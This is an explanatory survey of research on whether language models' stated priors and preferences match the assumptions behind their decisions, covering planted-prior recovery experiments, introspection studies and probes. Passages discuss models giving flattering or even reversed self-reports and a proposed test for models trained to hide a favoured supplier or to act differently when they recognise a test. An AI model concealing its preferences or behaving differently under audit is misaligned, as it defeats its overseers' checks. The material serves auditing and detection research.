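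In another experiment by Pal and colleagues, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool when unsure. Most searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but for some models confidence and searching were almost unrelated. The market price can't explain these results. In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o was fairly good at defending the answers it was confident in and giving up the others, while the Gemini models did no better than small open models.

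A model's calibration was a poor predictor of its consistency. The correlation between the two averaged only 0.17 across the experiments, though each correlation is very rough because it is based on seven models. A model that does well on seed questions therefore still needs a separate test of its decisions.

Pal and colleagues think the methods of asking are partly to blame, but they also doubt that a model always has one fixed confidence to report. Confidence estimated by repeated sampling agreed best with behaviour, at 0.61 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.47 for token probabilities and 0.36 for stated probabilities. But they used sampling only in the experiment with user challenges, and stated probabilities only in the other two, so the ranking may reflect the tasks as much as the methods.

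Models may also ignore the costs they are given. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least

λ / (1 + λ)

or 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, the models kept answering almost everything. At penalties of 10 or more on very hard exam questions, GPT-5-mini made the choice that its own stated confidence called for 26% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash 40%. An explicit instruction to use their confidence when deciding barely helped.

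This doesn't prove that the stated confidence was false, because a model could hold that belief and still disregard the penalty, a possibility that Yamin and colleagues' tests deliberately allow for. Either way, the manufacturer shouldn't leave the final decision to such a model. Wang and colleagues had a program apply the threshold to the stated confidence instead, which raised GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. Despite this big improvement, the stated confidence was still too high, since refusing every question would have scored zero.

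### Asking a model to predict its own behaviour

Models are bad at answering questions about their own behaviour. Asking the model how often it would drop a supplier with two defects in ten would save effort, but the question is about the model's behaviour rather than the rings, so the answer is likely to be unreliable.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, had GPT-4o choose between two brands of nappies, or neither, at 16 prices, 1,000 times per price. When they asked it to state its choice probabilities instead, its answers differed markedly from its actual choices. The token probabilities at the word that settled each choice matched the choice shares, as they should when a model samples at temperature 1. Using these probabilities, about a twentieth as many runs were enough to estimate the model's choices accurately. Where a provider reveals token probabilities,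 they are an efficient way to measure how a model decides, though they don't show which assumption lies behind the decision.

How often a model makes a choice also need not match the probabilities it states. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested whether models can choose at random with probabilities given in the prompt. Anthropic's Haiku and Google's Gemini always chose the more likely action, and another model chose the less likely one in only 6 of 960 replies. So there is no contradiction if a model states a 20% risk and never drops the supplier. A sensible decision-maker facing the same risk and costs would normally make the same choice every time.

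A model's stated preferences can also differ from its choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about 23 general principles and then gave them concrete choices. The share of answers favouring a principle shifted by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of these shifts may be reasonable. For example, one general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but in one of the concrete cases two people die instead of one, and someone could consistently answer the two differently. Gu and colleagues also warn that asking for the principle and the choice in the same chat biases the result, because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written.

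In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), however, models' motivation ratings, given for one task at a time, did predict which task they chose in separate sessions. When a model consistently preferred one task over another, it had rated the preferred task about 12 points higher on average.

Agreement of this kind doesn't show that a model has special knowledge of itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 to predict how their behaviour would vary across situations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.04, or 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions. Answers to the same detailed question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted the models' behaviour at least as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Asking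 about the model itself mainly made the answers more flattering.

The manufacturer can use the same control by asking a different model for its prior on velter rings and checking whether that prior predicts the first model's decisions as well as the first model's own stated prior does. If it does, the first model's stated prior may still help predict its decisions, but it isn't evidence that the model can report its own assumptions.

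### Reaching a verdict

Most of these experiments concern yes-or-no events in familiar fields such as medicine and trivia, with a single decision per case. A prior over a defect rate is harder to check, because a model could get the prior's centre right and its weight badly wrong. Capstick and colleagues compared whole distributions, but only for an old model. None of this work shows that a current model acts on its stated prior for a quantity that is new to it, or keeps using the same prior throughout a long job. Testing the method on a model with a planted prior can at least show whether the method would detect a mismatch.

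For velter rings, the manufacturer can fit a prior to the model's answers on half of his invented inspection results. If the stated prior predicts the model's answers on the other half about as well as the fitted one does, he can treat the two as the same. He should decide in advance how big a difference matters, perhaps one that would change which suppliers he keeps. He may also find that neither prior predicts the answers.

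He has to judge separately whether a prior is right, using seed questions about similar products. In this table, "right" means accurate enough on those questions for his decision.

| Stated and used priors | Right or wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Both right | Let the model decide, and repeat the check after any change of model or prompt |
| Agree | Both wrong | Put better data or a better prior in the prompt, then check that the decisions change |
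| Differ | Only the stated prior is right | Have a program apply Bayes' rule and the decision rule to the stated prior |
| Differ | Only the prior in use is right | Record the prior inferred from the decisions, and disregard what the model states |
| Differ | Both wrong | Use neither, and inspect more parts |
| No prior fits the decisions | Can't be judged | Simplify the task or change the model before asking again |

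## Testing the methods on assumptions planted in advance

If a model's stated prior for velter rings disagrees with the prior inferred from its estimates, the manufacturer can't tell which one is wrong. Agreement can mislead him too, since the two priors may match only because neither contains much information. A recovery experiment avoids these problems by training a known prior into a model and checking whether a method can recover it.

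For velter rings, the experiment has five steps:

1. Plant the prior. Train the model on records from many suppliers whose defect rates follow Beta(2, 18), without ever stating that distribution.
2. Confirm that the training worked. Give the model new inspection results and infer its prior in use from its estimates.
3. Elicit the prior in a fresh conversation, with no trace of those estimates.
4. Compare the elicited prior with the planted prior and with the prior in use.
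5. Run controls, such as putting the same questions to a copy of the model that never had the training.

If researchers don't confirm what the model learned, they can mistake a faithful report for an error. For example, they might plant a mean of 10% but the model learns 14%, in which case a report of 14% is faithful. Without controls, they can also credit a method that doesn't work, since a model that reports 10% after the training might have reported 10% without it.

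### Small transformers with a known prior

In the cleanest experiments, researchers train small transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) from scratch on coin flips, dice rolls or other invented sequences. Because the researchers choose the prior, they can calculate what an ideal Bayesian would predict after any sequence.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one transformer on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. After two heads in ten flips, an ideal predictor would give the next flip a 20% chance of heads under the first prior and 25% under the second. They then tested both transformers on coins of the first kind and measured the loss in bits, where halving the probability given to the actual outcome adds one bit to the loss. Over 256 flips, the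 transformer with the right prior had a loss 2.293 bits lower than the other. The difference between ideal Bayesian predictors with the same two priors was 2.290 bits.

Some assumptions are harder to plant. In another task, each symbol stood for a pair of independent parts, but the code linking symbols to pairs changed with every sequence. Two-layer transformers did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs altogether. Eight-layer transformers with more training came close to the ideal Bayesian predictor. They lost 0.040 bits per symbol more than a predictor that knew the true probabilities, while the ideal Bayesian predictor lost 0.038 more. If a method fails to recover a planted assumption, the model may therefore have been too small to learn it.

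A planted assumption can also survive much contrary evidence. Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on pairs with a fixed code, then shuffled the symbols so that the two parts were no longer independent. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's loss was still 2.31 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor that knew the truth. The gap for an ideal Bayesian predictor with the same false assumption was 2.30 bits. A model whose prior gives the truth zero probability can't learn it from any amount of data. For example, a model whose prior ruled out batches of defects would never learn from inspection results that a worn tool had spoiled a whole box.

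These losses show only that a transformer predicts as if it had the planted prior. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recovered the prior itself by having transformers generate long runs of data, the method suggested earlier for inspection results. They trained a transformer on flips of coins whose probabilities of heads came from a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and recorded the share of heads in each run it generated from an empty prompt. The shares closely followed Beta(1, 1). When each run began with 32 real flips, 5 of them heads, the shares followed Beta(6, 28), as Bayes' rule requires.

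Comparing best guesses would have been a weaker test, because different priors can lead to the same guess. Suppose two machine settings might affect the defect rate, and raising both by one unit raises the rate by one point. Under one prior, the settings share the effect, while under another, a single setting is probably responsible for all of it. If an operator then raises one setting and lowers the other, the average predicted change is zero under both priors. But the first prior puts most of its probability on a change near zero, while the second puts most of it on a clear rise or a clear fall. Aswadi and colleagues use a regression problem with this structure to argue for comparing whole distributions.

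Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer on eight regression problems and gave it examples from a new one. The distribution their method recovered matched neither that of an ideal Bayesian who knew only the eight problems nor that of one who knew the broader distribution the eight came from. They can't tell whether the transformer departed from both or the method failed, which is a serious limitation for an audit of new tasks. They also don't know whether the method works on language models.

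### When the model learns a different prior

Suppose researchers draw eight dice from a broad distribution and train a transformer only on rolls of those eight. The planted prior is that every new sequence comes from one of the eight dice. The transformer might instead predict as if the die could be any die in the broad distribution, which would improve its predictions on new dice but make them slightly worse on the training dice.

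The prior a transformer uses depends on the number of tasks it was trained on. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), transformers trained on up to about 64 regression problems behaved like a Bayesian with the planted prior and couldn't solve new problems. Above a threshold of roughly 2,900 problems, small transformers learned much as if they had trained on an unlimited supply, and could solve new ones. The prior can also change during training. With 32 problems, Aswadi and colleagues' transformer first came close to the broad prior, then moved towards the planted one as training continued.

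Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for the cause in an experiment with dice. Three common dice produced 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of rare dice shared the other 10%. The transformer identified which training die had produced a sequence when there were few rare dice, but with many it relied on the frequencies in the sequence, as it would under a broad prior. Adding rare dice also left fewer sequences for each one, and when Yan and colleagues kept that number constant, the shift disappeared over the range they could test. Making the network 16 times as wide only delayed the shift. Anyone planting a prior should therefore provide plenty of examples of each case rather than rely on a bigger model.

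A prior that a model uses can also come from its mix of training tasks, even when it looks like a general habit of the model. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the most recent ones. In half of the sequences it depended on the last symbol, and in the other half on the last three. Sequences of the first kind fit both rules, because a one-symbol rule is a special case of a three-symbol rule, but the transformers predicted them using only the last symbol.

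Bayes' rule explains this preference. With V possible symbols and a long sequence of T symbols, the log of the probability that a rule using the last s symbols gives the data is approximately

best fit − ½ × V^s × (V − 1) × log T

Both rules fit a simple sequence about equally well, but the second term penalises the rule with more numbers to estimate. With three possible symbols, the one-symbol rule has 6 free probabilities and the three-symbol rule has 54, so the three-symbol rule's penalty is nine times as large. Deora and colleagues found the same preference in regression with 20 features, of which only the first ten affected the outcome. With 10 to 19 examples, a rule using ten features and a rule using all 20 could both fit perfectly, and the transformer's predictions were closer to those of the ten-feature rule.

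A transformer trained only on the complex chains did not show the preference, so the preference wasn't built into the network. GPT-4 also followed the simpler rule in a small test where the examples fitted both "copy the first digit" and "take the majority of three digits". If researchers plant a simple rule in a language model and then recover it, they may only have found the rule the model already favoured. It is safer to plant something the model would not otherwise assume.

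A prior can also go in the prompt. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* trained a small transformer to infer which prior applied from 20 example datasets placed before the target data. In linear regression, the transformer's predictions closely matched a Bayesian calculation that used the same datasets, as long as the prior was within the range covered in training. Changing the example datasets changed the prior without retraining. A manufacturer could show a language model the records of 20 earlier suppliers in the same way, but would have to check whether the model used them as a prior.

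These small transformers handle only symbols or numbers, so they cannot answer questions about their priors. Researchers can use them to test methods for inferring a prior from behaviour, but need a language model to test methods that involve asking the model about its prior.

### Planting preferences in GPT-4o

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted preferences in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and then asked the models about them. The researchers invented 100 agents, mostly by assigning familiar characters a type of choice. For example, Macbeth always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options in each type of choice differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos.

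For each agent, a computer drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The agent always chose the option with the higher score:

score = Σ weight × attribute value

with the attribute values put on a common scale. An agent with a weight of 80 for natural light and −60 for floor area would tend to choose small, bright condos. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in all. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples.) The examples never stated the weights.

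To confirm that the training had worked, Plunkett and colleagues had each model make 50 new choices for each agent and used logistic regression to infer the weights behind those choices. They then asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without letting it state a choice, and averaged its answers to ten prompts per agent. As a control, they asked the original models, which had not learned the agents' choices, the same questions. Finally, they fine-tuned the models again on examples of correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half.

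The table shows the correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights inferred from choices | .84 | .87 |
| Inferred weights and the model's reports | .54 | .50 |
| Inferred weights and the original model's reports | .10 | −.01 |
| Inferred weights and reports, after training on correct reports | .74 | .75 |
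| Preferences nobody planted, before training on correct reports | .46 | .40 |
| Preferences nobody planted, after training on correct reports | .71 | .70 |

Planting the preferences worked well, and the reports clearly contained information about them. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of in a comparable study of people is about .80.

But a model could reach a correlation of .54 even if its reports didn't reflect how much each attribute matters. Suppose the inferred weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, like the planted ones, and a model reports only +50 or −50. If it gets the sign right 81% of the time, whatever the size of the weight, the correlation is .54. If it always gets the sign right, the correlation is .87, higher than any in the table for reports. However, weights inferred from 50 choices contain some random error, which lowers the correlation, so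 the reports may be somewhat more accurate than the correlation suggests.

Correlation is also unaffected by scale. A model that reported every weight at half its real size would still score 1. A model that made the equivalent error with priors would state every interval at half its proper width, which is close to the overconfidence that seed questions often reveal. A recovery experiment on priors therefore needs a stricter measure than correlation.

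### Random weights and separate conversations

Random weights prevent the model from using common sense to guess the planted preferences. If Plunkett and colleagues had planted a preference for large, bright condos, the original models could have guessed it because most people like those things. With random weights, an agent is as likely to dislike a high ceiling as to like one. The original models' correlations were near zero, so guessing didn't help much.

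Separate conversations prevent the model from inferring its preferences from its earlier choices. If Macbeth has just turned down three large condos in the same chat, any reader could infer that he dislikes them. The model would then be interpreting the transcript, and its answer would be weak evidence of what it could report without it.

When Plunkett and colleagues trained models on correct reports, they used the planted weights as the correct answers, rather than the weights inferred from each model's choices. The inferred weights describe the model's decisions better, but they may also be closer to common sense than the planted ones, for example by showing a weaker dislike of large condos than was planted. A model trained on them could then improve its score by learning to mix some common sense into its reports, which the researchers wanted to rule out.

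To test preferences that nobody had planted, the researchers introduced 100 new agents, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal, and inferred the weights from 100 choices per agent. Because these weights were not assigned at random, a model could do fairly well by reasoning about what Jean Valjean would like, and the extra training may have taught it to express such guesses on the right scale. The rise from .46 to .71 is still encouraging for anyone who wants useful reports, but it is weaker evidence that the model has special access to its own decisions. Asking a different model to guess the same weights would help separate the two explanations.

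### Reporting a preference or reciting a fact

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe Plunkett and colleagues' study as the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but they think it does not settle how the models produced their reports. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have stored a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes large condos", which the model could recite without examining how it makes decisions. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Singh and colleagues add that anyone who can sample enough of the model's choices can estimate the weights too, and that fine-tuning may create an ability to report that ordinary models lack.

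*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) shows how training a model on a behaviour can also produce correct answers about that behaviour. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to use randomly generated labels as the first or second word of its replies. The model could then correctly answer "What will my first word likely be?", a question it had never trained on. But it didn't need any knowledge of its own behaviour to do this, because it could just start its answer the way it had learned to start every other reply.

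A recited fact is as useful to the manufacturer as introspection, as long as it stays true. If later training changes how the model chooses suppliers but leaves the stored fact alone, the model will keep reporting a preference it no longer uses. The distinction also matters for assumptions nobody planted, because ordinary training may never have stored a fact describing them.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found some evidence that models' reports about themselves can keep up with changes in their behaviour. They trained models to predict features of their own replies, such as whether a number in the reply would be even. They then fine-tuned a model to behave differently, without new examples of self-prediction, and its predictions shifted towards its new behaviour.

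One study tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on examples of that behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B's predictions of its own behaviour were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's predictions of Llama, even though GPT-4o was more capable and had trained on the same examples. However, the models needed training to predict themselves well. GPT-4o's average accuracy at predicting itself was 32.6% before training, about what always guessing the most common answer would give, and 49.4% after about 30,000 examples. Even trained models failed on complex tasks, such as predicting features of a story they would write. Where they succeeded, they may have silently worked out the reply and then identified the feature, which would not help them explain why they gave that reply.

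Without such training, the evidence is mostly negative. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. They asked each model which of two sentences was better English and compared its answer with the probabilities it assigned to the sentences. Both methods usually picked the right sentence, but they agreed only weakly after allowing for chance. More importantly, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than expected from the similarity between models. The answers of a nearly identical model, such as a copy trained from a different random start, predicted those probabilities about as well.

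This may partly explain the disagreement with Binder and colleagues, who compared models as different as Llama and GPT-4o. A model could beat a very different model at predicting itself just because the two have different habits, although Binder and colleagues tried to prevent this by training both on the same behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar's results for more recent models were also negative. The present evidence gives little reason to expect an ordinary model to have special knowledge of its priors, but training might improve its reports. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents one such approach, an add-on module trained to make a fine-tuned model describe what the fine-tuning changed.

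### Simple preferences and no reason to hide them

The planted preferences were much simpler than most hidden assumptions. Each was a set of five weights that the agent multiplied by a condo's attributes and added up, so floor area mattered equally in a bright condo and a dark one. A real buyer might care about floor area only when the rent is low, and an assumption about a supplier might apply only to rings made after a change of factory. Conditional rules like these are harder to describe. Logistic regression with five weights would also miss them, so the experiment's reference answer would be wrong.

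The preferences were also recent and narrow. The models learned them from examples that all had the same format, and the questions used the same agents and attributes. A language model's assumptions about defect rates, by contrast, come from scattered text that may never mention velter rings. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compares planted preferences, preferences inferred from choices and reported preferences, so it shares this limitation. A preference for certain condos is also not a probability distribution, so a model might be able to report that it dislikes large condos but not how uncertain its estimate of a defect rate is.

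Plunkett and colleagues did not test concealment. Their training never rewarded a false report, so their results only cover whether models can describe preferences they have no reason to hide. Training that rewarded both favouring one supplier and appearing neutral, for example, might give a model a reason to hide its preference. When asked, the model could then state a reasonable prior that had nothing to do with its decisions.

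Testing for this would require planting the concealment as well. Researchers could train a model to favour one supplier and, in separate examples, to deny having a favourite. The model's reports would then be false by design, and researchers could check whether the other methods reveal the preference. Inferring the weights from decisions should work if the model decides the same way during the test as in real use. If it could recognise a test and choose differently, its decisions would mislead the researchers too, so they would need to hide the test among ordinary purchases. A method that passes an experiment like Plunkett and colleagues' could fail this one completely.

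### A recovery experiment for quantiles

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that plants a prior in a language model and tries to recover it by asking for quantiles. A related study, *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), recovered known posterior distributions from language models' probabilities rather than stated quantiles. Each experiment used 520 scenarios, and the study's 90% uncertainty sets covered the right answer in 94% of new cases for one of the two models tested and 90% for the other.

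A version for quantiles could use 100 invented parts, including the velter ring. For each part, a computer draws a mean defect rate between 5% and 40% and a prior weight equivalent to between 5 and 100 observed parts. These define a Beta prior. Drawing the two independently keeps a model from guessing the weight from the mean.

The computer then draws 200 suppliers for each part and writes a short record for each one. A record might state that two of the first ten velter rings were defective, and that the supplier's defect rate over the following year was 12%. Researchers fine-tune the model on all 20,000 records, which never mention a distribution, a quantile or an average. Each part needs many suppliers because the spread of a distribution is hard to learn from a few examples. With Beta(2, 18), a standard deviation estimated from 200 suppliers' rates would typically be off by about 7%,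 compared with about 20% for an estimate from 20 suppliers.

To check that the planting worked, the researchers give the model inspection results for a sample size it hasn't seen, such as 20 rings. If the model is using a Beta(2, 18) prior, its estimate should be 5% after no defects and 15% after four. Two such estimates are enough to calculate the mean and weight of the model's actual prior, as in the imaginary-sample method. Testing five results for each part, with ten fresh conversations per result, would take 5,000 answers. If the inferred priors bear little resemblance to the planted ones, the planting has failed, and the experiment can't be used to test elicitation methods.

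The researchers then ask for plausible limits, a median and quartiles, in that order, in ten fresh conversations per part. They average the answers and compare them with the prior in use. A part counts as recovered if it meets two conditions:

- The stated median falls between the 35% and 65% quantiles of the prior in use. For Beta(2, 18), that means between about 6.5% and 11.3%.
- The range between the stated quartiles contains between 35% and 65% of the prior in use, where a perfect answer would contain 50%.

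With Beta(2, 18), stated quartiles of 6% and 12% would just pass, because 37% of the distribution lies between them. Quartiles of 8% and 10% would fail because only 12% lies between them, even though they are centred in the right place. A correlation between medians would not reveal this error.

Two controls should answer the same questions. One is the original model without the training. The other is a copy trained on the same 100 priors with the part names shuffled, so that "velter ring" goes with a different prior. If the shuffled copy's answers matched the first model's priors, the match could not have come from what the shuffled copy learned about each part.

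A reasonable standard would be to recover at least 80 of the 100 parts, while each control matches no more than 30 of the first model's priors. If a control's medians fell at random across those priors, about 30 would meet the first condition alone. With 80 successes, the 95% interval for the method's true success rate would be about 71% to 87%. These cut-offs are a matter of judgement, and a manufacturer whose decision depends on a narrow range of defect rates might want stricter ones. The researchers should set the cut-offs before they see any answers.

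Researchers could also use the same trained model to test whether iterated learning recovers the spread of a prior as well as its centre. Testing both methods on one model would show which recovers more of the 100 priors, and whether they tend to fail on the same parts.

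## Looking for the assumption inside the model

Suppose the model's stated mean defect rate for velter rings is 10%, and its estimates also imply a prior centred on 10%. The report is faithful, but the match could be a coincidence. The model might output 10% for any question about small metal parts, while something else shapes its estimates and also produces 10%. Matching answers can't rule this out. A more convincing test would be to change whatever produces the estimates and see whether the report changes too, which requires access to the model's internals.

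A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, and passes it to the next layer. Anyone with the model's weights can record these numbers, or change them partway through and let the model finish its answer.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, show that a model's report about itself can be right for the wrong reason. They trained small models to report how active one of their own neurons was, and the reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value while the model was reading, the reports for neurons in late layers usually had almost no relation to the new value. The models had presumably learned to predict the neuron's activity from other signals that normally occur with it, a shortcut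 known as *causal bypass*. Training on overwritten values largely fixed the problem, but only for the neurons and layers included in the training.

Overwriting a prior is much harder than overwriting the value of one neuron, because nobody knows which numbers to change. Researchers have therefore started with simpler assumptions that they planted themselves.

### Learning a preference before being able to report it

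In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau repeated the experiment that planted invented characters' preferences in GPT-4o, but used open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They call a report *grounded* if it arises from the process it describes, and reserve "introspection" for reports that are both faithful and grounded. They trained *adapters*, small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed, on examples that contained only the characters' choices and no reports.

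Models of every size learned to choose much as the characters would, with correlations of about 0.9 between the planted preferences and those inferred from the models' choices. The models' reports were much less reliable. Before training, all but the smallest model gave reports that matched their choices better than chance, probably because both followed common sense. After training, common sense no longer helped the reports match the choices, because the planted preferences were random.

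In the main run, the 32-billion-parameter model acted on its planted preferences before it could report them reliably. At checkpoint 1,000 (a copy saved partway through training), the correlation between planted and inferred preferences was 0.82, but the correlation between inferred and reported preferences was only 0.25. By checkpoint 3,000, these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. An auditor at the earlier checkpoint would have found preferences that the model acted on but mostly couldn't report, although nobody had trained it to hide them.

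The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative correlations between what they reported and what they did. A model like this might tend to choose quiet hotels and report a preference for noisy ones. Such a report is worse than useless, because someone who trusted it would correct the model in the wrong direction. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for the negative correlations.

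The delay doesn't always occur. These models had to answer immediately. When the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter model reason first, its reports stayed fairly faithful throughout the one training run they checked. Google's Gemma 4 31B also showed no delay. Its reports improved along with its decisions in some runs and stayed poor in others. A manufacturer should therefore let a model reason before it states a prior, but can't assume that more training will make its reports faithful.

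### Tracing decisions and reports to the same layers

Atkinson and colleagues used *layer ablation* to find where the 32-billion-parameter model stored the preferences. They removed the adapter from the first layer, then from the first two, and so on through all 64, measuring after each step how well the model's decisions and reports matched the planted preferences. They then repeated the process starting from the last layer. A sharp drop in the match shows that the layers just removed were important. In the faithful checkpoint, the drops came five or six layers earlier than in the unfaithful one.

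Where a model stores a preference could matter because information passes through the layers in order. If the layers that put a preference into words come before the layers that store it, the model can use the preference to make decisions but can't report it.

*Layer freezing* tests this idea more directly by controlling where a model can store what it learns. When the researchers trained adapters on all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, the model couldn't report faithfully. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and froze the rest, its reports became markedly more faithful, and its decisions still correlated at 0.75 or higher with the planted preferences. When they trained only later layers, the match between reports and decisions was close to zero or negative. This is better evidence than the ablations because changing where the model could store what it learned changed its reports.

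They then asked whether decisions and reports depended on the same parts of the model. The method, *attribution patching*, works like this:

1. Start from the early, unfaithful checkpoint and the late, faithful one. Give each a small new adapter, trained on the same choices by one new character.
2. Ask for a decision. Turn the new adapter up gradually from off to full strength, and use the model's gradients (how sensitive its output is to each small change) to estimate how much each part of the adapter contributed to the answer.
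3. Do the same while the model reports its preferences.
4. Compare the two lists of contributions, a and b, using their cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ a_i b_i / (√Σ a_i² × √Σ b_i²)

The similarity is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and around 0 if the lists have nothing in common. Across 32 pairs of models, it averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. Contributions to reports peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to decisions also peaked at layer 38 in the faithful models, but at layer 49 in the unfaithful ones. This fits the idea that the preference arrived too late to be reported in the unfaithful models.

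Gradients only estimate what would happen if a part were switched off, so the researchers also tested this directly. They kept the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and gave the model the other task. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

An auditor could calculate this similarity without reading the report, which might help when a report is too complicated to check. But the measure isn't yet reliable enough to judge a single model. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.26 among faithful models and 0.10 among unfaithful ones. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves, a random faithful model would score higher than a random unfaithful one about 82% of the time, and about one in six faithful models would score below the unfaithful average.

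Another weakness is that every faithful model in the comparison came from the late checkpoint and every unfaithful one from the early checkpoint. The experiment compares the same two checkpoints 32 times, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap. When Atkinson and colleagues looked at 100 characters within the early checkpoint alone, the correlation between similarity and faithfulness was only 0.20.

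### Reading a belief from the activations

Comparing the location of two computations doesn't reveal what the model assumes. In small transformers, researchers have managed to read the assumption itself. The experiments by Yan and colleagues with common and rare dice also included simpler transformers trained on just three dice. To find the transformer's belief about which die it was seeing, they averaged its activations over many sequences from each die and subtracted the overall average. The result for each die is its *task vector*. Partway through a new sequence, the activations were approximately

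overall average + Σ β_k × v_k + effect of the latest roll

where v_k is the task vector for die k and the weights β_k add up to one. As the transformer saw more rolls, these weights closely followed the posterior probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for the three dice.

The transformer also used these weights. When Yan and colleagues replaced them with random ones, the predictions moved towards those the new weights implied. The gap between the two, measured by KL divergence (zero for identical distributions), fell from 0.11 to 0.03. This is almost exactly what an auditor would want, a belief they can both read and change. However, the formula fits less well near the start of a sequence, where a prior matters most.

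Looking only at task vectors shows how a model weighs the tasks it knows, but it may also miss most of what the model assumes and infers about a new task. Transformers trained on many rare dice handled unfamiliar dice using a different set of directions in their activations, nearly at right angles to the task vectors. Removing the task-vector directions destroyed the transformer's ability to learn about the common dice from their rolls, but reduced what it gained from the rolls of unfamiliar dice by only 12%. Removing the other directions reduced that gain by 96% for unfamiliar dice and 4% for common ones.

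Ordinary language models show signs of similar structure. Yan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B statements by one of three invented personas. As the number of statements rose from 0 to 128, the weight on the right persona rose from a third to 0.95. But they chose the three personas in advance, so the weights couldn't reveal a persona they hadn't considered. They also didn't test whether changing the weights changed what Llama wrote.

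Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, ran such a test on ordinary models. They used a *linear probe*, a formula that predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of a model's activations. Researchers fit the weights on cases where they know the answer, then test the formula on other cases. They gave six open models long strings of letters generated by invented random processes. Each process moved between hidden states, and the best way to predict the next letter was to keep track of how probable each state was.

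The probes recovered these probabilities well, with R² values between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Probes trained on shuffled probabilities failed, and interfering with the activations the real probes had identified made the models' predictions worse. But the main results came from activations recorded after at least 15,000 letters, when the models had largely learned how each process behaved. The recovered probabilities were much less accurate near the beginning, when a prior still has some influence.

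### Information a model holds but doesn't use

A successful probe shows that information is present in an easily extracted form, but not that the model uses it. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found an example of this difference in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. They studied two versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommended flights after seeing which flights a user had picked before. One version was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and the other on the user's actual choices.

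Probes could recover beliefs about the user's preferences from both versions, though more accurately from the first. The researchers then inserted a different belief into the activations and checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when it should. On this test, the version trained on the Bayesian assistant scored 77%, while the other scored 52%, close to chance, so it seemed to make little use of the belief the probe had found. When the researchers put that belief into an explicit formula for choosing flights, the result agreed with the ideal assistant 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own recommendations.

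Even in the better version, the belief was readable in the upper layers, but changing it there had no effect. An auditor who found a sensible prior there could easily be wrong about what drove the decision.

Probes also need labels to train on. Tsvilodub et al. and Balcells et al. used the beliefs an ideal Bayesian would hold, which is a good way to test whether a model holds the right belief. But the manufacturer wants to know the model's own prior for velter rings, which may be wrong, and has no examples labeled with that prior.

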